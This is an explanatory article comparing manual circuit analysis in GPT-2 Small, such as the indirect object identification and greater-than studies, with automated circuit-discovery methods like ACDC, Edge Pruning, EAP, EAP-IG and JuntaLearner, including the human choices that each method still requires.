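# How much human design circuit discovery needs, and how automated methods compare with manual analysis

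## What is a circuit, and how do researchers find one by hand?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its output. Much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find one, researchers must work out which parts belong to the circuit (localisation), then what each part does and how the parts together produce the behaviour (explanation). In manual analysis, a researcher does both, choosing each experiment after reading the result of the last.

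The best-known manual studies analyzed GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still test new methods on it, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues did in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026).

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

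Two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, read from the residual stream and write back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can bring forward information about an earlier name. How much a head draws from each earlier position depends on how well the query at its current position matches the key at the earlier one, and the information it moves is called the value. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

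Because all parts of the model add to the same stream, a later part can read what any earlier part wrote. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph, with the parts as nodes and the paths from earlier parts to later ones as edges. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Researchers use ablation to test whether a part matters: they remove the part's information and see how the output changes. The simplest method is to set the part's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the activation having its usual size. A less disruptive method is to replace the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share.

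Researchers can also replace the part's activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how the output changes, which is called activation patching. The different prompt, called a counterfactual or corrupted prompt, is a version of the original altered so that the behaviour no longer gives the same answer. Putting a counterfactual activation into a normal run shows how much of the behaviour the model loses without the part's usual information. Conversely, putting a normal activation into a counterfactual run shows how much of the behaviour that part alone can restore.

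The usual argument for patching, rather than replacing activations with zeros or averages, is that each part of the model takes only values it would really take on some input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeat this argument in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. But patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a programming task in which each pair of prompts shares one variable name. Patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token, although the model cannot do the task without that part.

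Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use, with the full model written as G,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A common choice for m is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model −0.5, and the circuit 2.7, then f = (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. A score of 1 means the circuit and the full model do equally well on the measure. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer.

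A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but other parts of the model may do the same job, so researchers also ablate the circuit itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" for how much of the behaviour remains, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. These scores depend on how researchers measure them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to how faithfulness is measured often change the score significantly.

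### The workflow and its decisions

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared several published circuit studies in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and found that they followed the same procedure. The researchers picked a behaviour, wrote a set of prompts that brings it out, chose a metric, and decided how finely to divide the model into nodes. Then they patched repeatedly, removing as many nodes and edges as they could without losing the behaviour. The search usually starts at the output. The researcher finds the edges into it that matter, then repeats the search from the nodes at the other end of those edges. Finally, the researcher has to explain the nodes and edges that remain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the researcher repeats the process with slightly different prompts or finer units.

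Every stage leaves something for a person to settle.

| Stage | What the researcher decides | Typical options |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Which behaviour to study | Completing a name, a year or a repeated phrase |
| | Which prompts bring it out, and which counterfactual prompts to set against them | Sentence templates with random words; the same sentences with one fact altered |
| | Which number measures the behaviour | Logit difference; probability difference; distance between the output distributions of circuit and model |
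| Dividing the model | What counts as a node | Heads and MLPs; a head's queries, keys and values separately; single neurons; one node per token position |
| Patching | What replaces a removed activation | Zero; an average; the value on a counterfactual prompt |
| | How small an effect must be before a part goes (the threshold) | A fixed cut-off; a fixed number of parts |
| Explaining | What each part does, and which experiment would show it | Inspecting where heads attend; prompts built to isolate one kind of information |
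| | When to stop | When the explanation satisfies the researcher |

Some of these choices make the later ones easier. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers mostly pick a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with a search algorithm called ACDC and left the other stages to people.

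### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, mainly at Redwood Research, set the pattern for manual analysis. Such studies were rare at the time. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues picked it because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can write down a procedure that solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every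 word was a single token, so positions lined up across sentences. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small assigned the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

They ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages, because zeros had given noisy results. They took the averages over a second set of prompts, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names in each sentence. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over the IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name is a duplicate, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. They averaged within each template to keep the grammar constant. Their nodes were attention heads at particular token positions, and they did not ablate the MLPs.

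Their main tool was path patching, a technique the study introduced. Ordinary patching of a head disturbs everything that comes after it, so one cannot tell whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching tests a single route, from a sending head to a receiver, which may be another head's queries, keys or values, or the end of the residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual one, and store all activations.
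2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its original value. The MLPs recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver to the recorded value and letting everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

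Wang and colleagues began at the output, patching the direct route from each head to the logits, and found a few heads in the last layers with large effects. Three of them (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9) supported the right answer. These three attended mostly to the right name, with an average attention of 0.59. The researchers then tested whether the heads copy whatever they attend to. If each head attended perfectly to a given name, that name would be among the head's five most favoured outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called the three heads name movers.

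Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, behave like the name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge and avoid a heavy penalty when it is wrong. Whether such heads belong in a circuit depends on the study's aim. Mueller and colleagues distinguish studies that look for parts that raise performance from studies that look for parts with a strong effect in either direction, and note that many papers mix the two aims.

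The team next asked what steers the name movers towards "Mary". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads that attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the first. They named these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) and suspected that the heads signal both which name and which position to avoid. To separate the two signals, they used prompts that kept, scrambled or reversed each one. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where a signal counts as 1 when intact, −1 when reversed and, for the name, 0 when random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position thus matters more than the name. The team then worked back to the heads that detect the repetition of "John".

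The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, through the previous token heads |
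| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying after ablation of the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They kept eight of these heads, using a 2% effect cut-off that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. They guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random, but did not settle the question.

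Compensation of this kind can mislead anyone who scores parts one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that standard patching gave the backups an effect of 0.74 and the original name movers only 0.14, because patching the originals causes the backups to fill in. When the team held later heads at their normal values to prevent this, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This compensation came to light in 2022 because a researcher decided to run one more experiment on a circuit that already looked finished.

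Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, without the baseline in the formula above. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. For completeness, they used a stricter test than the reverse test described earlier: they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The two stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to say what the circuit lacks. In the minimality test, every head contributed, though some contributed as little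 as 1% of the original logit difference.

A comparison with a simpler circuit is perhaps more informative. The team built a naive circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the backup and negative heads, the two less clear-cut induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the circuit of 26. Removing heads at random or class by class did show that the naive circuit was less complete, but the removals found by deliberate search broke both circuits about equally badly. The number of heads was not quite settled either, since the abstract of a workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28, also in seven classes.

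If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

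They also report what they could not explain. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the MLPs do something that their explanation does not cover. The team did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce a position signal, a role missing from earlier descriptions of such heads. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

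### Greater-Than and the design of a counterfactual

The IOI team used counterfactual sentences in which no name is the right answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) took a different approach in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Their metric was the total probability of the years above the start year minus the total probability of the rest, which came to 81.7% for the full model.

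The tokeniser limited which years the researchers could use. It always encodes "1700" as a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never appears in GPT-2's normal input, and a prompt that required that pair would be unnatural. The researchers therefore left out all single-token years. They also excluded the highest and lowest remaining years of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

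For the counterfactual, they changed only the last two digits of the start year, to 01. The sentence is still a normal request for a later year, so the same parts of the model should respond to it. But a part that normally favours years above 32 will favour years above 01 once patched, and the model starts to give probability to wrong answers such as 1715. By the same reasoning, Hanna and colleagues recommend as a general rule that a counterfactual prompt should be the same length as the original, differ by only one or two tokens, have a different right answer, and belong to the same sort of task. For a study of factual recall, they suggest pairing "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of".

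Even with this careful design, patching changed where the heads attended as well as what they copied, because the heads that read the start year pay less attention to it when it is 01. Patching the queries and keys alone reduced the circuit's performance by 15%. The choice of counterfactual also determines what the experiment measures. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a random name replaces one of the original names in an IOI prompt. The experiment then tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which differs from how it produces the right name at all.

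Using path patching, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit made up of the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and a handful of attention heads that pass them the start year. When only this circuit received the true prompts and everything else received the 01 version, the model scored 72.7% on the metric, about 89% of the full model's score. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. To learn what each component does, the researchers converted its output directly into scores for the possible years. The attention heads favoured the start year itself, MLPs 9 and 10 favoured the years after it, and MLP 11 favoured roughly the first 50 of those. The researchers could not say conclusively how the MLPs compare years. No single neuron does it, but the combined output of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 gives a rough version of the comparison.

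The final experiments needed little computing. They all ran in under 24 hours on one type of graphics processor, the Nvidia A100, and the path patching took no more than an hour. Hanna and Liu did the initial experiments, Hanna developed and ran the final set, and Variengien supervised. Conmy and colleagues say that the patching stage takes researchers a lot of time, and that the amount of manual inspection is a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

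## How do search algorithms find a circuit?

Search algorithms automate the patching stage of the workflow. A researcher supplies the behaviour, the prompts and the computational graph, and the program returns the nodes or edges that make up the circuit. Even GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

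*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the problem as finding, among all subgraphs that leave out at least a chosen share of the edges, the one whose output stays closest to the full model's. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs, which is too many to try on a real model, so every algorithm uses some shortcut.

Most of them measure closeness with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

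D(G‖H) = Σ P_G(v) × log(P_G(v) / P_H(v))

Here G is the full model and H is the circuit, with every edge outside the circuit set to its counterfactual value. P_G(v) and P_H(v) are the probabilities they give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

A toy model with three parts makes the shortcuts easier to compare:

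output = min(1, A + B) + 0.1C

On the normal prompt, A, B and C all equal 1, so the output is 1.1. On the counterfactual prompt, they all equal 0, and so does the output. A and B are duplicates, since either one alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1. C adds the remaining 0.1, so the smallest circuit that reproduces the full output consists of C and either A or B. Because the toy model's output is a single number, this example uses the change in that number in place of the KL divergence.

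### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, copies what a researcher does by hand:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store all activations. Begin with H as the full graph.
2. Take the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace the edge's activation with its counterfactual value and run the model. Call the graph without this edge H′.
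4. Delete the edge permanently if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where τ is the threshold. Otherwise put it back.
5. Continue until no remaining node has untested edges.

Step 4 compares H′ with the current circuit, so the result of each test depends on earlier deletions. Suppose ACDC tests A first in the toy model. The output stays at 1.1 because B is still there, so ACDC deletes A. Deleting B would now lower the output by 1, so ACDC keeps B unless τ is above 1. Deleting C would lower the output by 0.1, so ACDC keeps C if τ is 0.05 and deletes it if τ is 0.2. With τ at 0.2, the circuit is B alone, with a faithfulness of 1.0 / 1.1, or 0.91.

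If A and B are duplicates, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Nothing in the model favours either one, and a researcher who looks only at the finished circuit will not learn that the one it kept has a duplicate. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting. They tested edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and edges from higher-numbered heads before edges from lower-numbered ones. They report one case where the order affected the results.

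ACDC needs a person to provide the graph, the two sets of prompts, the measure, the threshold and the order. The course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) attribute its reputation less to the algorithm than to the idea that software can do this stage of the work and that researchers can test the software on known circuits.

### Learning a mask

Another approach adjusts all parts of the circuit together by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each part gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the part's normal activation is kept, with the counterfactual activation making up the rest. Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while setting as many masks as possible to 0.

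Cao, Sanh and Rush developed an early version, subnetwork probing, in 2021. Their aim was to find a subnetwork from whose activations a simple classifier (a linear probe) could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits with three changes. They removed the probe, made KL divergence the training measure, and filled in closed parts with counterfactual activations instead of zeros. The quantity to minimise is, in outline,

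loss = D(G‖H) + λ × (amount of the model kept)

A person chooses λ, which sets the price of keeping a part. After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

Subnetwork probing masks nodes such as heads and MLPs. Edge Pruning, the method by Bhaskar and colleagues, masks edges, which allows a finer circuit. The input to node i becomes

Σ [ z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × y′_j ]

where y_j is the output of an earlier node j, y′_j is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and z_ji is the mask on the edge from j to i. Each node now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program can no longer add everything into one shared residual stream. It has to store the earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory.

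In the toy model, the masks turn the output into min(1, z_A + z_B) + 0.1z_C. C stays open if λ is below 0.1 and closes if λ is above it, so λ has the same effect as ACDC's threshold. For A and B, opening one fully and closing the other gives the same output and the same penalty as leaving both half open, and it isn't obvious how to round half-open masks. Edge Pruning avoids this problem by drawing masks at random during training from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. If A and B were each open half of the time, both would be closed in a quarter of the runs, and the first term would average 0.75. Keeping one always open and the other always closed keeps it at 1. Training should therefore keep only one of the two, although which one is again arbitrary.

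Edge Pruning replaces a fixed λ with a target for the share of edges to remove, and raises that target gradually during training. The method needed some manual adjustment. Bhaskar and colleagues found that training with edge masks alone often stalled with too many edges still open, so they added a second set of masks that can close all of a node's outgoing edges at once. Training also tends to stop slightly short of the target, so they advise setting an unreachable target of more than 100%. The user must also choose a cut-off for rounding the masks, such as 0.5.

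Because masks are trained parameters, they can overfit the prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore used separate prompts for training, validation and testing. Earlier studies had evaluated circuits on the same prompts used to find them. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges and is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuits they found for evaluating Boolean expressions matched the full model's performance with about 1,600 edges, or roughly 0.04% of the total.

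### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of patching all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, building on an approximation that Nanda had proposed. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂v

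The first factor is the change in u's output between the normal and the counterfactual prompt. The second is the gradient of the measure L with respect to v's input on the normal prompt, which is how fast L changes with that input. Their product is a linear estimate of how much patching the edge would change L. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients at every node. The program ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores, averaged over many pairs of prompts, and keeps the top k, where k is a number that a person chooses.

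In the toy model, A + B equals 2 on the normal prompt, well above the point where the first term reaches its maximum, so a small change in A or B has no effect. Both therefore have a gradient of 0 and a score of 0. C has a gradient of 0.1 and a score of 0.1. If the user asks for a circuit with one part, EAP returns C, which produces only 0.1 of the full model's output of 1.1.

Actually patching A, B and C one at a time would also change the output by 0, 0 and 0.1, because the output needs only one of the two duplicates. The straight-line estimate therefore doesn't cause this problem, but in real models it does add errors. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with actual patching in a small model that completes Python documentation strings. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects (R² = 0.27), and EAP estimated the typical effect at about twice its true size.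 For the outlying edges they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, so the slope at the start overstated the total effect.

EAP also cannot use KL divergence as its measure. On the normal prompt with nothing patched, the circuit and the full model are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0. The gradients are therefore all 0, which makes every score 0. The user has to supply a measure designed for the task, such as the logit difference.

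### Averaging the gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed the flat gradients by borrowing integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each word of an input contributes to an output. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the counterfactual input s′ with the normal input s in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂v, taken at s′ + (k/m)(s − s′) for k = 1, …, m

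Words cannot be blended directly, so the program blends the vectors that represent them at the model's input.

Suppose A, B and C in the toy model all rise together from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from the counterfactual to the normal prompt. The gradient for A and B is 1 during the first half, when A + B is below 1, and 0 during the second. It averages 0.5, so A and B each score 0.5, while C scores 0.1. The scores add up to 1.1, the whole difference in output between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which would give A and B 0.4 each here, because only two of the five steps fall in the first half.

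EAP-IG therefore ranks both duplicates above C. A two-part circuit would contain A and B and output 1.0, although A and C would give the full 1.1. Which result is more useful depends on whether the researcher wants the smallest working circuit or a list of every part that can do the job.

Flat gradients also cause problems in real models. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which a faithful circuit needs. Many of the heads it selected had no path from the input. When Hanna and colleagues removed such disconnected parts, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left. EAP-IG did not have this problem. It also works with KL divergence, because the gradients at the blended inputs are not zero.

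Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was better than EAP at picking out the top 50 or so edges, but not at estimating all of them. Its total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the ranking from real patching. They also chose edges with a greedy search over the scores, because taking the highest-scoring edges gave less faithful circuits. A person therefore also has to choose the rule for turning scores into a circuit.

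### What each search costs

The table gives the cost for one batch of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One for each edge tested | None | More edges |
| Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning | At least one for each training step | One for each training step | More training steps |
| EAP | Two | One | Only larger models and more prompts |
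| EAP-IG | m, plus one on the counterfactual | m | More blending steps |

ACDC does not test edges into nodes that have already dropped out of the circuit, so it needs fewer passes than the graph has edges. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran it on ten behaviours in GPT-2 Small, and each took between 3,401 and 19,940 passes. But the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so ACDC soon becomes impractical for larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues call it prohibitive for CodeLlama-13B.

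Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then ACDC to test what remains. On the documentation task this worked better than EAP alone. But ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has wrongly discarded, and in the toy model a strict first cut would leave only C.

### Parts that cover for each other

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are similar to the duplicates in the toy model. They take over when a researcher removes the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed JuntaLearner, a search algorithm that combines two remedies, for such cases.

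One remedy is to patch several parts together. In the toy model, patching A and B together lowers the output by 1, while no single patch lowers it by more than 0.1. The other remedy, for backups that are normally inactive, is to hold the backup at its normal value. Suppose B is 0 as long as A is 1, and switches to 1 when A is removed. Removing A then has no effect on the output, because B replaces it. If the experimenter holds B at 0, removing A lowers the output by 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the parts they hold fixed "witnesses", a term from the theory of actual causality. In a standard example from that theory, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Suzy's throw seems to make no difference, because the bottle would have broken anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, it breaks only if Suzy throws.

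JuntaLearner works on attention heads and proceeds as follows:

1. Give each head a trainable number that sets how likely the program is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to these numbers and taking the k highest.
3. Patch all the heads of a set together. Hold a chosen share of the later heads at their normal values.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring sets more likely.
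5. Reduce k in stages, so that large sets first reveal joint effects and smaller sets then separate the heads.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded over the whole run. The top heads form the circuit, at whatever size the user wants.

The team compared JuntaLearner with other methods on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three measures: faithfulness, "kill" (the loss of performance when they patched the circuit itself) and "net" (kill minus the average damage to other tasks). They averaged each measure over circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight.

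| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the lower three rows come from ranking heads by how much they help the right answer. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect, as Syed and colleagues did, gave lower scores for all three methods.

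With one setting for each model, JuntaLearner was barely better on average than patching heads one at a time. The top row is a generous estimate because it uses whichever setting scored best on each task. The clearest sign that interactions matter is that starting with large sets and shrinking them beat training on single heads throughout, on all three measures in all three models. Holding later heads fixed lowered all the scores in GPT-2 Small and Llama, even though it puts GPT-2's name movers back above their backups. In Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the other two.

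JuntaLearner saves time only on large models, because its running time does not depend on how many heads there are to choose from. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head in turn. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching. It also adds decisions for the user, including how large the first sets should be, how many later heads to hold fixed, and whether to reward sets for being necessary, sufficient or both.

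### One search policy for many behaviours

All these methods run a new search for each new behaviour. Khadka tested whether a program could learn a general way to search through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The resulting policy is a small neural network that chooses the next cut to make in GPT-2 Small's graph.

EAP-IG first scores the edges and passes the top 3,000 to the policy. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one node, or stop. After every cut, one forward pass measures the faithfulness of what is left. The reward is the change in

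Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, f* − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the current faithfulness and f* is a target. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and Khadka made λ large so that the policy would rarely accept it. The target is slightly below the faithfulness of the full set of 3,000 edges, so the program can work it out for each behaviour once a person has fixed the margin.

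Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the completion of Python documentation strings. Khadka then applied it, without further training, to seven other behaviours, including gendered pronouns, simple logical puzzles and capital cities. Faithfulness, here based on KL divergence, was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.83 for one of the puzzles. After brief extra training on each new behaviour, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to 0.995.

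The extra training worked much better from the trained policy than from a random start. Policies that started at random still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger after more than twice as many training rounds, so some of what the trained policy learned carries over. The trained policy also does more than repeat EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not appear in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours tested.

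The policy is not yet a practical replacement for running a separate search for each behaviour. For IOI, ACDC found a circuit of 211 edges in 11,918 passes. The policy needed only 2,528 passes, but its circuit kept 1,123 edges. Khadka reports that ACDC's circuits were smaller for nine of the ten behaviours. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, while ACDC averaged around 8,300 per behaviour. Without extra training, the policy would have to handle roughly a hundred behaviours before it used fewer passes overall than ACDC. The extra training takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC uses for the whole search.

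Khadka also chose behaviours to suit the method, leaving out induction (the continuation of a repeated sequence) because finding a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to handle. For every other behaviour, the policy still needs pairs of prompts and a measure for the first ranking by EAP-IG.

### Assigning roles during the search

The methods so far leave a person to explain the circuit. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) try to do part of this explanation during the search. They replace specific roles, such as name mover or S-inhibition head, with two general ones. A "passthrough" node moves information along largely unchanged, and a "functional" node transforms it.

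To tell them apart, the program compares how similar the tokens are to one another before and after the node:

FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

X is the node's input and Y is its output. Sim is a table of the similarities between all pairs of tokens, and the bars denote the overall size of a table. A low FI means that the node barely changed the relations between tokens. The measure is very crude for a single MLP neuron, because the neuron outputs just one number per token and the formula keeps only its sign.

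S³martCirc gives every node three trainable probabilities, one for each possible role (unimportant, passthrough or functional). It alternates between training them to preserve the model's behaviour and training them to match FI. The method's full name includes "self-supervised", which refers only to the roles, since they need no human labels. The search still needs prompts for a chosen task and their correct answers. Performance fell sharply when the team trained on KL divergence alone, without the correct answers.

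On a task of completing three-letter acronyms in GPT-2, disabling the circuit that S³martCirc found cut accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 55% for a circuit found by activation patching. The S³martCirc circuit was also larger, with an average of 60 nodes compared with 35. This test shows that the model needs the nodes, but not that they are sufficient by themselves. It is therefore a weak basis for judging methods such as Edge Pruning, which look for sufficient circuits and which Zheng and colleagues had to adapt to find nodes instead of edges. When Zheng and colleagues had S³martCirc find all the nodes before assigning any roles, disabling the resulting circuit cut accuracy by only 4.3%. They take this as evidence that the roles help the search.

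The two labels explain little of what a node does. S-inhibition heads and previous token heads are both labelled passthrough, although they do quite different jobs in the IOI circuit. The same node can also get different labels on different tasks. In the acronym circuit, earlier researchers found that heads 8.11 and 10.10 can each play either of two roles, depending on the experiment. S³martCirc labelled one passthrough and the other functional. Zheng and colleagues accept that their labels do not recover the detailed roles found by manual analysis.

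### Generating the prompts

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs thirteen search algorithms through the same commands. A user can switch between algorithms by changing a name. They have tested six of the algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on several families of models, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. EAP-IG is the recommended default.

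Eleven of the thirteen algorithms need counterfactual prompts, while IBCircuit and CD-T need only normal prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask with a penalty on the information that passes through it. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Seth and colleagues regard writing matched pairs of prompts as the main practical obstacle for users with their own data, and as one reason circuit research has stayed with a few standard tasks.

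CircuitKIT automates some of the work of preparing prompt pairs. A user can write a template that turns each row of a dataset into a pair, and for some public datasets the library detects which columns hold the question and the answer. If there are no counterfactuals, it can generate them by swapping a name for another of the same type, replacing a word with one of the same grammatical class, or reversing who does what to whom. By default it discards pairs with unequal numbers of tokens, because EAP and EAP-IG subtract activations position by position. Before the search begins, an optional check rates the dataset green, yellow or red, based partly on whether the model answers correctly often enough.

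These tools reduce the labour, but someone still has to decide whether a swapped name or a reversed sentence suits the behaviour being studied, or accept the software's default.

For every method, a person must supply the behaviour and the units of the graph, and must explain the finished circuit, although S³martCirc adds its two labels. The table lists what else a person must supply for each method.

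| Method | Prompts | Measure | What sets the circuit's size | Other choices |
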